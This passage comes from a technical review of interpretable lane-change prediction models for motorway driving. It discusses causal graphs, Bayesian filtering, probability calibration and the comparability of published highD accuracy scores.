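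The same numbers give a rough estimate of the speed difference's effect. If it acts only through TTC and there are no confounders, the probability of a left change without a critical TTC must be about 0.20, because 0.18 × 0.43 + 0.82 × 0.20 ≈ 0.24. With a much faster target, the overall probability of a left change becomes 0.62 × 0.43 + 0.38 × 0.20 ≈ 0.34. The speed difference thus raises this probability by about 0.10, which an importance score for TTC alone couldn't show.

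The explanations are also contrastive, which means they cover why the model rejected the other manoeuvres. In the illustration, a right change has a baseline probability of 0.28, and setting the target's lane to "rightmost" lowers it to 0.08. The lift of −0.20 answers the question "why not right?" (On a real road the probability should be close to zero, except near an exit.)

Two highD sequences show the method on real traffic. In the first, the model predicted a left change from 7.16 s before the crossing, and its confidence was 95% at 5 s. The causal chain ran from the speed limit to the target's high speed, then to the speed difference, the time to collision (TTC) and the left change. In the second, the prediction switched to a right change 4.52 s before the crossing. Its chains ran through the TTC to the vehicle ahead on the right and the TTC to the follower, while the target's lane counted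 against a left change. An engineer can check each step against the recording, but two selected sequences can't show how often the chains make sense.

But the chains don't fully describe how the model reached its prediction. Each lift is an average over all traffic, so a critical TTC has the same lift whether the left lane is free or blocked, whereas the prediction uses the combination of categories in the actual scene. Once all 47 categories are known, the prediction depends only on the manoeuvre's direct parents. Rush hour isn't one of them, so changing only that category would not affect the output. The early steps of a chain explain how the scene may have come about, which is more useful to an accident investigator than to an engineer looking for a fault in the model.

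The arrows are easy to read, but the neural networks behind them are still opaque.

### Measured effects and three checks

Manzour and colleagues trained on 450,000 highD frames and tested on 150,000, divided equally among the three manoeuvres. No recording contributed frames to both sets. The lane-change frames come from the five seconds before the crossing, which contain 125 frames. If the team used every frame, the 150,000 training frames for left changes came from only about 1,200 lane changes.

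They estimated the effects and ran three checks with DoWhy, a software library for causal analysis. The checks only work when the outcome has two possible values, so the figures below combine left and right lane changes. Each figure is a change in the probability of a lane change.

| Input | Change | Effect | Placebo | Random common cause | 80% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral speed | Centred → moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
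| TTC to vehicle ahead | Diverging fast → critical | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Lateral acceleration | Neutral → strongly rightward | 0.488 | −0.002 | 0.482 | 0.486 |
| Speed relative to vehicle alongside on the right | Much faster → similar | −0.452 | −0.001 | −0.458 | −0.455 |
| Speed relative to vehicle ahead | Similar → much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.370 |

The effects of TTC (0.451) and the speed difference (0.379) don't show which factor matters more, because the TTC row compares two extremes while the speed row starts from a middle category. Part of the effect of the speed difference also passes through TTC, so the two figures overlap.

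The effects would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, because two-thirds of the frames in this dataset precede a lane change. Suppose a critical TTC raises the probability of a lane change from 0.45 to 0.90 in the balanced data. If only one frame in ten preceded a lane change and nothing else differed, the same evidence would raise it from about 0.04 to 0.33, an increase of 0.29 instead of 0.45.

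The placebo check replaces the real input with a random one, whose effect should be close to zero. All five placebo effects were close to zero, which suggests that the estimation procedure doesn't find effects where there are none. But the check can't rule out confounding, because a random input would have no effect even if a confounder had badly distorted the original estimate.

The second check adds a random variable as an extra common cause. Since this variable has no connection with the input or the manoeuvre, it can't behave like a real confounder. The third check repeats the estimate on 80% of the data. If that means 80% of the frames, chosen at random, nearly every lane change is still represented, so the result is little evidence that the estimate holds for other drivers. Leaving out whole recordings would be a stricter test.

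DoWhy also has a more demanding check, which simulates an unobserved confounder from the data and is described in PyWhy's documentation, *dowhy.causal_refuters package*. An analyst could use it to find out how strong a hidden cause would have to be to reduce the 0.451 effect of TTC to zero. Manzour and colleagues do not report this check, but they acknowledge that passing the other three doesn't prove real-world causality. *DoWhy* (2021), the paper that presents the library, points out that analysts have no true answer to test such estimates against.

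### What the graph depends on

A driver's route is a hidden cause because it influences both TTC and the manoeuvre, but highD doesn't record it. For example, a driver about to leave the motorway may accept a low TTC and stay in the lane. In the earlier example, an analyst without density data could observe the 38% but couldn't calculate the 50%. Missing route data creates the same problem, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

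Geffner and colleagues prove that DECI finds the true graph if it has unlimited data and certain assumptions hold, including that there are no hidden common causes. They can't guarantee this for discrete variables, and all 48 variables in the lane-change model are discrete. In their experiments, DECI's performance did not fall severely when the data broke some of the assumptions. But on one artificial dataset, it assigned only 60% probability to the correct graph and 40% to one with some wrong arrows.

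Time to collision (TTC) is an exact function of the gap and the closing speed. An appendix to *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) explains that if Y is an exact function of X, then Y adds no information about a third variable once X is known, even if Y is that variable's direct cause. With exact measurements, the data therefore can't show whether drivers respond to TTC or directly to the gap and closing speed.

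Replacing the numbers with worded categories hides this problem but doesn't solve it. A gap of 20 to 40 m and a closing speed of 5 to 10 m/s allow any TTC from 2 to 8 s, so the TTC category contains detail that the gap and speed categories don't. TTC may look like a direct cause partly because of this extra detail.

It is also unclear what an intervention on TTC means. The simulation cuts the arrows to TTC from the gap and the speed difference, so a simulated car can have a critical TTC to a vehicle that is pulling away from it, which no driver could bring about. Asking what would happen if the target drove 5 m/s slower would make more physical sense, because a driver can choose to slow down.

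Some of the permitted arrows are also debatable. In the graph, density affects the gap, but density is a count of the same vehicles whose spacing makes up the gaps. Traffic also contains feedback, as when a driver slows down because the gap is small and the gap then grows. A graph of a single moment can't represent this without a loop. Manzour and colleagues plan to add richer structures over time.

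The most useful next test would be to train the model several times, with different random starts and slightly different constraint matrices, and check which causal arrows appear in every run. The published study does not report such a test.

### Other causal models and other datasets

The lane-change model has so far been tested only on highD, but other researchers have tested causal methods on driving scenes where the right answer is fairly clear. In *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) used scenes with a leader, a follower that reacts to it and an unrelated vehicle in another lane. A method should find one causal link, from leader to follower. Some of the ten methods came close to a perfect F1 score on simulated scenes, but the best score on real scenes was about 0.565.

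DECI was not among the ten methods, which each worked on one short scene at a time and had far less data to learn from. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on success with simulated data.

In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour* (2023), Howard and Kunze replayed each scene in a simulator without the leader's action, without the follower's reaction and without either. If the follower needed to brake only because the leader had braked, the leader's action counted as a cause. The best version, which looked only at whether the vehicles would collide, reached an F1 of 0.649 on 3,396 highD scenes, about 0.2 above the best method that used observations alone.

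*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) includes the driver's motives in the explanation. From the action a driver chose, the method estimates how much that driver valued speed, a safe distance and staying in lane. It then plans the driver's next action twice, once in the recorded scene and once in a simulated scene where another driver did not act. If the two plans differ enough, the method can produce an explanation such as "the other car's overtaking caused this driver to slow down, because this driver puts safety first".

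The method's performance was measured on 115 highD scenes, with examples shown from two other datasets, inD and exiD. The method needs the driver's actual behaviour as an input, so it can explain a manoeuvre afterwards but can't predict one.

The best evidence from more than one dataset comes from path prediction. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius and colleagues, 2024) presents CRiTIC, a network that learns which vehicles influence which others and blocks information from the rest. A penalty on the number of these influences makes it select only a few vehicles. On two datasets, this approach made predictions up to 54% more robust to changes involving irrelevant vehicles and improved performance in unfamiliar settings by up to 29%.

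CRiTIC's arrows represent a weaker kind of cause, though. They are based on Granger causality, in which one vehicle "causes" another's motion if its past movements help predict that motion. Two cars that brake for the same unseen truck could meet this definition if one always brakes slightly earlier, even though neither affects the other.

Greater robustness also doesn't prove that a network has found the right causes. Jost and colleagues trained a path predictor five times and compared its behaviour with human labels of which vehicles were relevant. The relevant vehicles were only slightly more likely than chance to improve its predictions. A filter that compresses the information about neighbouring vehicles made the predictor more accurate and more robust, but no better at telling relevant vehicles from irrelevant ones. With such labels for highD, researchers could test the lane-change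 model's causal chains in a similar way.

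## Tracking the probability of a lane change over time

The Alcalá group's knowledge-graph predictors start afresh with every video frame, so one noisy measurement can switch their output from "keep" to "left" and back in less than a tenth of a second. Kılınç and colleagues instead use a recursive Bayesian filter, which keeps a probability for each of the three manoeuvres and updates them with every new frame.

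### Why a planner needs more than a label

The planner is the software that decides when the ego vehicle brakes or changes lanes. If the prediction it receives flips between "keep" and "left", the planner has to brake and release repeatedly or wait until the prediction settles, and waiting uses up some of the warning time.

Even a steady label leaves out how likely the lane change is. Suppose that failing to react to a lane change is ten times as bad as losing some time and comfort by slowing down early. The planner should then slow down whenever the probability of a lane change exceeds 10%. A model could label two cars "keep" when one has a 2% probability of changing lanes and the other 45%, but the planner should slow down only for the second.

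The probability must also match how often drivers actually change lanes. If a model gives 5% in situations where 20% of drivers pull out, the planner holds its speed when it should slow down. Chugh and Dorn (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, argue that accurate predictions alone are not enough for this kind of decision. Road users react to one another, measurements contain noise, drivers' intentions are only partly visible, and some situations are rare in the training data.

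### The recursive update

Like the Alcalá predictor, the filter uses Bayes' rule, but its prior is the result from the previous frame instead of a fixed share of the training data. This requires two assumptions:

- **Independence:** once the current manoeuvre is known, earlier measurements add nothing to a prediction of the new ones.
- **Short memory:** the current manoeuvre depends only on the manoeuvre in the previous frame.

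Independence lets the filter score each new frame by itself. Short memory lets it carry the past forward in just three probabilities. Together they give

P(m now) = P(new measurements | m) × Σ [P(m | m′) × P(m′ one frame ago)] ÷ Z

where m is one of the three manoeuvres, the sum runs over the three possible manoeuvres m′ in the previous frame, and Z makes the three results add up to 1. P(new measurements | m) is the likelihood, which measures how well the new frame fits the manoeuvre. P(m | m′) is a transition probability, such as the chance that a car classed as "keep" one frame ago now counts as "left". Kılınç and colleagues estimate these from highD.

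Suppose the filter gives a car a 90% probability of keeping its lane and 5% for each kind of change. The new measurements are six times as probable before a left change as before lane keeping, and half as probable before a right change. The next frame brings the same evidence again. Leaving out transitions, the calculation is:

| | Keep | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
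| Relative likelihood | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.025 |
| Probability after one frame | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Probability after two frames | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.005 |

The first frame isn't enough to change the prediction, but the second is. An engineer can repeat every step with a pocket calculator.

Transitions make little difference over one or two frames. With a 4 s horizon, a car counts as "left" for about 100 frames before the crossing, so the chance that it still counts as "left" in the next frame is about 99%. Transitions matter more after a long stretch of lane keeping. Without them, the probability of "left" could shrink to one in ten billion, and it would then take 13 frames, each favoring "left" by 6 to 1, to make "left" the more likely class. If the filter allows a 0.1% chance per frame of switching from "keep" to "left", four such frames are enough.

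### Where the assumptions fail

Consecutive highD frames are only 0.04 s apart, so the second frame in the example could be almost a copy of the first. It would then add hardly any evidence, and the probability of a left change should stay near 24% instead of rising to 66%. The filter double-counts overlapping frames, much as the Alcalá predictor double-counts overlapping inputs.

The short-memory assumption fails because the "left" label begins 4 s before the crossing and ends at the crossing, so it becomes certain to end as the 4 s run out. But the filter gives it the same 1% chance of ending in every frame. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions hold only approximately, since each label depends on the next few seconds of driving, but they treat the deviations as negligible.

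The starting probabilities also affect the result. In most of the experiments, the filter uses only the last 0.4 s of data and starts that window with a probability of one third for each manoeuvre. With that start, the first frame in the example would put the probability of a left change at 80% instead of 24%. Equal starting probabilities suit a test set with equal numbers of each manoeuvre, but they would tend to cause false alarms in ordinary traffic, where most cars keep their lane.

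### Two ways to score the evidence

The likelihoods come from either the Gaussian mixtures or the boosted trees described earlier. The mixture model uses three Gaussians for each manoeuvre, nine in all. With only the four measurements of the target's own motion as inputs, the Gaussians have 126 parameters, plus their weights. An engineer could print these on one page and check, for example, that the Gaussians for left changes are centred on leftward speeds. With 16 inputs there are 1,368 parameters, and most describe how pairs of inputs vary together, which is much harder to judge.

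Boosted trees estimate the probability of each manoeuvre given the measurements, but the filter uses the probability of the measurements given each manoeuvre. Kılınç and colleagues therefore divide each of the trees' probabilities by that manoeuvre's share of the training data. If half the training examples are lane keeping, a quarter are left changes and a quarter are right changes, outputs of 23.5%, 70.6% and 5.9% for keep, left and right become likelihoods in the ratio 1 : 6 : 0.5, as in the example.

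The settings allow up to 400 trees per manoeuvre, each with up to 31 end points. That makes up to 37,200 end points altogether, too many for a person to read. Kılınç and colleagues describe their method as explainable, with no black box in the background. That description is fair for the four-input mixture, which is three to four points less accurate than the trees at a 4 s horizon. With the trees, a person can follow how the filter combined the evidence, but not why the evidence favoured "left" by six to one.

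The transition probabilities are readable in both versions, but they are the same in every scene. Until the likelihoods are applied, the filter gives a driver stuck behind a truck the same probability of switching from "keep" to "left" as a driver on an empty road. *DNC-IMM* (2026) presents another lane-change filter for highD, in which a neural network corrects both the transitions and the likelihoods. This could make the filter respond better to the scene, but it adds an opaque step to the part that a person could otherwise check.

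### Fewer flips and longer warnings

The flip rate is the share of frames in which the predicted manoeuvre differs from the previous frame's. At 25 frames a second, a flip rate of 1% means one flip every four seconds.

Kılınç and colleagues compared the filtered trees with "stacked" trees, which use no filter and take all the measurements from the last ten frames (160 numbers) as input. The filtered trees' predictions flipped about a third less often at similar accuracy. Both versions used 0.4 s of data, so the filter's advantage comes from how it combines the frames. Giving the filter a longer memory reduced flips further, and even with unlimited memory, balanced accuracy was less than one point lower than without filtering.

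A low flip rate proves little by itself, because a model that always predicts "keep" never flips. A better test is to count sustained warnings, in which the probability of the correct manoeuvre stays above a threshold from a set time before the crossing until the crossing. By this measure, the filtered trees caught more lane changes than the stacked or unfiltered trees for warning times up to about 3 s.

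The filter's advantage disappeared when a single brief rise above the threshold counted as a warning. The unfiltered trees then did about as well as the filter at short warning times, and the stacked trees did better at long ones. The filter is therefore better at sustaining a detection than at making one earlier.

The threshold in these tests allows 5% of lane-keeping vehicles to cause a false alarm at some point while in view. An ego vehicle that tracked three neighbours at a time, each for the 13.6 s of a typical highD recording, would get more than 30 false alarms an hour. A planner could respond to most of them by slowing slightly, but not by braking hard.

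### When a neighbour is out of sight

Drone footage captures every vehicle, so Kılınç and colleagues simulated missing data. They hid the distance and relative speed for each of the six neighbouring positions at random, in 40% or 80% of cases, but kept the target's own motion visible. In one version, the missing values in each frame were independent of those in the previous frame, and in another they came in bursts averaging 1 s.

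The mixture model can leave missing inputs out of the calculation (marginalising). For a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this only requires deleting those inputs from the averages and the covariances, which describe how the inputs vary together. The trees can't do this because their comparisons need a value, so Kılınç and colleagues filled the gaps with default values, training-set averages or the last value observed. The table shows balanced accuracy, in per cent, at a 4 s horizon.

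| Model and treatment of missing data | None hidden | 40% hidden | 80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, marginalising | 89.8 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Mixture, target's own motion only | 91.0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| Trees, default values | 94.3 | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| Trees, average values | 94.4 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
| Trees, last value carried forward | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Default values are dangerous because they make a lane with an unseen car look empty, although they appear only slightly worse than the alternatives here. Suppose the target is closing on a truck while a fast car that the ego vehicle can't see approaches from behind on the left. The default values put the nearest vehicle in that lane 250 m back at the same speed as the target, as they would if the lane were free. The model then overestimates the chance that the target will pull out now. If the truck is the hidden vehicle, the model underestimates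 that chance. An occupancy flag doesn't help, because its default value is also "empty".

The table understates this problem because Kılınç and colleagues trained the trees on data with artificially hidden neighbours, so they could learn that "250 m" sometimes means "unknown". Without this training, trees with default values did much worse when many neighbours were hidden. With it, their recall for left changes still fell from 93.8% to 89.8% at 80% dropout, whereas carrying the last value forward kept recall above 94%.

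Carrying the last value forward works well for short gaps in the sensor data because traffic changes little in a fraction of a second. After one second, the stored distance is wrong by 3 m for a car approaching at 3 m/s and by 15 m for one approaching at 15 m/s. A truck can block the view for much longer than a second, and a car that the sensors have never detected has no last value. Real gaps also aren't random, since the target vehicle often hides the one ahead of it.

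In one experiment, Kılınç and colleagues also hid the target's own motion, so the filter could use only its previous probabilities and the transitions. Extending the memory window to 3.2 s or more then raised the mixture's balanced accuracy from roughly 65% to about 85%.

### Checking and correcting the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the moments to which it gives an 80% probability of a lane change do precede one. To measure this, Kılınç and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins by stated probability and calculate the expected calibration error:

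ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |average stated probability − observed frequency|

Suppose a model gives 60 cars a 90% probability of changing lanes, and 48 of them (80%) do. It gives another 40 cars a 10% probability, and four of them (10%) do. The gap is 0.10 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Because the ECE is an average, it can be small even when one bin has a large gap. The uncorrected boosted trees had an ECE of 0.056, but when they gave probabilities between 20% and 40%, lane changes were considerably more common than predicted. Errors in this range would be especially harmful to planning, because the decision to slow down is often close there.

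Kılınç and colleagues tried three corrections, each fitted to vehicles that they had kept out of the training data:

- Isotonic regression fits a staircase that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. If 45% of cars with a stated probability of about 30% change lanes, 30% becomes 45%. The staircase never goes down, so a car with a higher stated probability never ends up below one with a lower one.
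- Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three adjustable numbers.
- The Venn–ABERS method fits the staircase twice for each new car, once as if it will change lanes and once as if it won't. This gives a range instead of a single probability, and a wide range is a sign that the correction itself is uncertain.

| Model | Correction | Balanced accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | None | 89.8 | 0.093 |
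| Mixture | Isotonic | 89.4 | 0.036 |
| Mixture | Beta | 89.2 | 0.054 |
| Mixture | Venn–ABERS | 89.4 | 0.041 |
| Trees | None | 94.4 | 0.056 |
| Trees | Isotonic | 95.0 | 0.022 |
| Trees | Beta | 94.9 | 0.031 |
| Trees | Venn–ABERS | 95.2 | 0.034 |

Isotonic regression cut the error by about 60% for both models and barely affected accuracy. The ranking of the three methods is less certain, because each test used only about 480 moments. In a bin of 48 moments with a true frequency of 97%, chance alone makes the observed frequency differ from the true one by nearly two points on average, so the corrected trees' error may already be close to the smallest this test can detect.

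A more serious limitation is that two-thirds of the test moments precede a lane change, as in the causal model's data, so even the corrected probabilities would probably be too high in ordinary traffic, where lane changes are rarer. An engineer who knows the true share of lane changes can easily adjust the probabilities, but that share varies with the road and the traffic.

These errors were also calculated with left and right changes combined into one class. An ego vehicle in the lane to the target's left mainly needs the probability of a left change. When the error after isotonic regression was calculated separately for each of the three manoeuvres and then averaged, it was 0.029 for the mixture and 0.021 for the trees.

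### Probabilities on unfamiliar data

A correction fitted to highD may not hold for other roads or drivers. *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer* tests the same type of network on motorway data from Germany and Hong Kong. The network trained on German data was 85.4% accurate in Germany and 71.9% accurate in Hong Kong. Most of that drop is due to the Hong Kong data being harder to predict, since even a network trained on Hong Kong data reached only 75.6% on the same test. Training on the other country's data therefore lowered accuracy by about 3.7 points in Hong Kong and 3.5 points in Germany. The study does not measure calibration, so it does not show whether the networks became less confident as their accuracy fell.

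Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *CARE*, but for pedestrians and cyclists instead of cars. Their network predicts whether a person will go straight, turn left, turn right or stop. Before learning these labels, it is trained to fill in hidden parts of recorded movements and to tell real movements from scrambled ones. Training also penalises reliance on patterns specific to one combination of rainfall and time of day.

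Under familiar conditions, the network was 84.0% accurate, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.023. When Gao and colleagues kept one combination of rainfall and time of day out of the training data and tested the network on it, accuracy was 80.6% and the Brier score was 0.308. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened. By the usual definition, a perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast that gives each of four classes a 25% probability scores 0.75.

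They also report an ECE of 0.049 on unfamiliar conditions, but for a version in which they froze most of the network and trained only a simple final layer, so comparing it with 0.023 wouldn't show how much the unfamiliar conditions worsened calibration. The test is also fairly mild, since a new road or country could differ from the training data much more than a change in weather or time of day.

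Ideally, a predictor would indicate when its estimates are unreliable. A 50% probability can mean that drivers in this situation split evenly, or that the model was trained on too few similar cases to give a reliable estimate. The filter of Kılınç and colleagues would output 50% in both cases. Chugh and Dorn distinguish them by training several networks from different random initialisations. If all the networks give 50%, the uncertainty probably comes from the drivers' behaviour, but if some give 10% and others 90%, it comes from the models.

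Chugh and Dorn apply this idea to predicted paths instead of manoeuvres. They then use conformal prediction, which uses separate data to adjust the size of the predicted regions so that they contain the vehicle's true position at a chosen rate, such as 90%. That rate is an average over all traffic, so the regions could still miss far more often in rare, abrupt cut-ins. The evaluation uses only highD, so it doesn't test whether the networks disagree more on unfamiliar roads. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is also difficult in related tasks. In *Latent Uncertainty Representations for Video-based Driver Action and Intention Recognition*, Vellenga, Steinhauer and colleagues (2025) note that existing methods based on a network's last layer vary in how well they detect such inputs.

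*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) moves a predicted probability closer to 50% as the input becomes less familiar. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a number that grows with the input's unfamiliarity. Dividing by 3 lowers a probability of 95% to 73%, which is sensible caution. But the probability of a lane change is usually far below 50%, and the same correction raises 2% to 21%. A planner that slows down at 10% would then slow down for almost every car on an unfamiliar road.

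## Does interpretability cost accuracy?

On straight motorways, interpretable models are almost as accurate as opaque ones when the lane change is less than about three seconds away. They seem to lose more accuracy when predicting further ahead, but how much is uncertain because few researchers have tested both kinds on the same data. Most claims about a trade-off are based on scores from different papers, which are hard to compare.

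### Published scores on highD

The table lists F1-scores on highD, in per cent. The upper rows give the score at exactly the stated time before the lane change. The lower rows give the score over the one-second interval starting at that time, so the "2 s" column covers two seconds to one second before the lane change.

| Model | What a person can read | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
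| **At a fixed time** | | | | | | |
| Boosted trees (2022) | Very little | 97.1 | 95.2 | – | – | – |
| Dual transformer (2023) | Very little | 99.0 | 91.8 | – | – | – |
| Knowledge graph (2023) | Table of probabilities | 97.9 | 98.0 | 93.6 | 66.5 | – |
| **Over one second** | | | | | | |
| LC-LLM (2024) | Written reasons | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.0 | – |
| Dual transformer, retrained | Very little | 93.8 | 91.7 | 86.2 | 79.0 | – |
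| Knowledge graph (2025) | Table of probabilities | 95.5 | 95.8 | 92.4 | 76.0 | – |
| Causal model (2026) | Graph of causes | 96.3 | 96.0 | 95.4 | 89.3 | 80.9 |

The top three rows come from the comparison table that Manzour and colleagues compiled for their causal study. The lower rows come directly from the papers that tested the models. The 2022 trees are part of a model by Xue, Xing and Lu. That model uses a recurrent network (LSTM) only to predict the path, so the scores shown are for the trees.

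The partly readable models perform well. At exactly two seconds, the first knowledge-graph predictor scores highest of the three. The causal model scores two to four points lower than LC-LLM, but it outscores the retrained dual transformer in every interval, by more than ten points in the fourth second.

But no model in the table is fully interpretable. The knowledge-graph predictors compute their probabilities from opaque vectors, and the causal model uses neural networks for the relationships its arrows represent. The table therefore can't show how much accuracy a fully interpretable model would lose.

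### Why the scores are hard to compare

The upper and lower rows measure different things. The first knowledge-graph predictor scored 93.6% at 3 s, 82.8% at 3.5 s and 66.5% at 4 s, so its average from 3 to 4 s would be about 81%. Comparing the causal model's 89.3% with the 66.5% instead of this average would overstate the gap between the two models by about 15 points.

The papers also measure prediction time from different moments. Peng and colleagues count back from when the car's centre crosses the lane marking, and Manzour and colleagues from when the car reaches it, which is 0.5 to 0.8 s earlier in a smooth lane change of three to five seconds. The causal model therefore has to predict the same lane change earlier. Shifting LC-LLM's scores by this difference lowers its score for the third second from 98.1% to about 94 to 96%, level with the causal model's 95.4%. LC-LLM still leads by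 more than two points in the first two seconds.

How researchers divide the data also affects measured accuracy. Frames in highD are 0.04 s apart, and a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves 2 cm in that time. If researchers assigned 80% of the frames to training at random, 96% of the test frames would have an immediate neighbour in the training data. A flexible model could then score well by memorising those neighbours.

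Peng and colleagues split their data by recording, as do Manzour and colleagues, so no recording supplies both training and test data. Kılınç and colleagues split by vehicle, which is a weaker safeguard because two cars from the same stretch of traffic can end up one in training and the other in testing. De Cristofaro and colleagues split short segments of driving at random, so one car can supply a lane-keeping segment for training and a lane-change segment for testing.

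Leaks of this kind help flexible models most. In Khelfa and colleagues' results, logistic regression missed 30.3% of left lane changes in training and 31.0% in testing, while a single decision tree missed 22.5% and 31.5%. On a test set that closely resembled the training data, the tree would look about eight points better than the regression, even though it did no better on the actual test set.

The mix of manoeuvres in the test set also affects accuracy. Peng et al. and Manzour et al. test on equal shares of the three manoeuvres, while De Cristofaro et al. use lane keeping for half of their examples. The same boosted-tree model from Kılınç et al. would be 94.5% accurate on the first mix and 95.5% on the second.

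When test data keep the natural mix of lane changes and lane keeping, overall accuracy can hide most of the errors. Only about 9% of cars change lanes in the data used by Khelfa and colleagues. They report a total accuracy of about 98% at four seconds for a combination of several methods, but it missed 12.2% of left changes and 20.5% of right changes.

Finally, the models receive different amounts of driving history. LC-LLM uses 2 s, the filter of Kılınç and colleagues uses 0.4 s, and the Alcalá predictors use a single frame. A longer window leaves fewer usable lane changes.

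Even with the same data and window, a network's settings can matter as much as its type. De Cristofaro and colleagues tried three versions of each type. Their recurrent networks ranged from 75.1% to 81.4% in accuracy with a one-second window and a 6 s horizon, and their transformers ranged from 83.0% to 87.4% with a three-second window and a 5 s horizon. A researcher who tunes a new model carefully and quickly rebuilds the models it is compared with can easily produce a gap of that size. This may partly explain why the dual transformer scores 99.0% at one second in the upper rows but 93.8% over the first second after Peng and colleagues retrained it.

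### Readable and opaque models side by side

The filtering study that Kılınç and colleagues published in August 2026 comes closest to a direct comparison. The table shows percentage accuracy on test samples, half of which were lane keeping.

| Horizon | Gaussian mixture | Boosted trees | Published transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 96.6 | 98.6 | 96.7 |
| 4 s | 91.7 | 95.2 | 92.5 |
| 5 s | 80.0 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
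| 6 s | 80.6 | 89.2 | 83.9 |

Kılınç and colleagues ran the mixture and the trees but took the transformer's figures from De Cristofaro and colleagues. They used the same sampling method as that group but didn't have the same test samples.

The trees outperformed the transformer at every horizon, with only a fifth as much driving data. This suggests that lane-change prediction on highD doesn't require a neural network. It doesn't show that a model can be readable without losing accuracy, because nobody can read an ensemble with tens of thousands of leaves.

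The mixture is the better test of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. It matches the transformer at 3 s and is less than a point behind at 4 s. It trails the trees by 2.0 points at 3 s, 3.5 at 4 s, 11.8 at 5 s and 8.6 at 6 s.

The two largest losses are approximate. The mixture scored lower at a 1 s horizon (95.1%) than at 2 s (98.0%), although the shorter horizon should be easier, so chance or an unstable fit can probably move its scores by a few points.

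The losses also reflect the choice of inputs, not just readability. The mixture in this table uses 16 inputs, but it is easier to read and more accurate with only the target vehicle's own four. Another readable model might therefore lose less accuracy.

The simplest method in the study, a threshold on lateral speed, was the least accurate at horizons of 3 s and longer, and it fell further behind as the horizon grew. It did poorly at long horizons mainly because it ignores the surrounding scene.

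Khelfa and colleagues' comparison is more controlled because all their methods used the same cars and the same eight gaps and speed differences. They tested a single decision tree and a support vector machine, in addition to the logistic regression and the small neural network that outperformed MOBIL.

| Method | Left changes missed | Right changes missed | False alarms (right lane / left lane) |
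|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 31.0% | 46.2% | 2.1% / 1.5% |
| Single decision tree | 31.5% | 42.9% | 3.2% / 1.2% |
| Support vector machine | 44.3% | 50.9% | 0.8% / 0.5% |
| Small neural network | 22.8% | 33.3% | 2.2% / 1.9% |

The neural network missed the fewest lane changes, and it is small enough to inspect. With eight inputs and two hidden units, it has 21 parameters, compared with nine for the logistic regression. An engineer could plot what each hidden unit responds to. The support vector machine is harder to follow than the regression or the tree, and it missed more lane changes than either.

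Some of these differences only reflect how each method balances misses against false alarms. When Khelfa and colleagues trained on equal numbers of lane-changing and lane-keeping examples, all the trained methods had errors of roughly 10%. Across the full range of trade-offs between misses and false alarms, the neural network still performed best. The support vector machine also did well, as did the logistic regression to a lesser extent.

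Khelfa and colleagues combined six methods in ten ways, but the added complexity barely improved accuracy. The best combinations had total errors of about 5% in the right lane and 4% in the left, much the same as the small network alone. The six methods tended to fail on the same cars, with an average correlation between their errors of about 0.64. This suggests that the remaining errors came largely from information missing from the eight inputs, which a more opaque model with the same inputs couldn't recover.

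### How many alarms are correct

A score on a balanced test set also says little about how often an alarm would be correct on the road. If r is the recall for lane changes, f the share of lane-keeping moments that cause a false alarm and s the share of all moments that precede a lane change, then

precision = rs ÷ [rs + f(1 − s)]

Suppose a model has 95% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. If 5% of 10,000 moments precede a lane change, it gives 475 correct alarms and 190 false ones, so about 71% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% do, it gives 95 correct alarms and 198 false ones, so about 32% are correct.

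Real traffic can fall between these two cases. In highD, about one vehicle in ten changes lanes, and the median vehicle is in view for 13.6 s. With a 4 s horizon, roughly 3% of moments precede a lane change (0.1 × 4 ÷ 13.6), and about 60% of the example model's alarms would be correct. The share of moments that precede a lane change is higher in congested traffic. Westny and colleagues found lane changes in 5.4% and 6.3% of their samples from the two NGSIM motorways, although they had raised these percentages by sampling lane changes more densely and discarding half of the lane-keeping samples.

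The next table applies the formula to published results. The calculation assumes that left and right lane changes are equally common and that recall and false-alarm rates stay the same in ordinary traffic.

| Model and horizon | Recall | False alarms | Correct alarms at 5% | Correct alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 3 s | 96.1% | 2.7% | 65% | 27% |
| Four-input mixture, 4 s | 88.2% | 3.1% | 60% | 22% |
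| Boosted trees, 4 s | 92.6% | 1.7% | 74% | 35% |
| LC-LLM, 4 s | 97.3% | 3.3% | 61% | 23% |
| Recurrent network, 4 s | 80.1% | 2.6% | 62% | 24% |

The last two rows come from tests by Peng and colleagues. LC-LLM's macro F1 is 11 points above that of the recurrent network, but the two would have almost the same share of correct alarms. LC-LLM is still the better predictor because it catches far more lane changes, but it would not reduce needless reactions by the ego vehicle.

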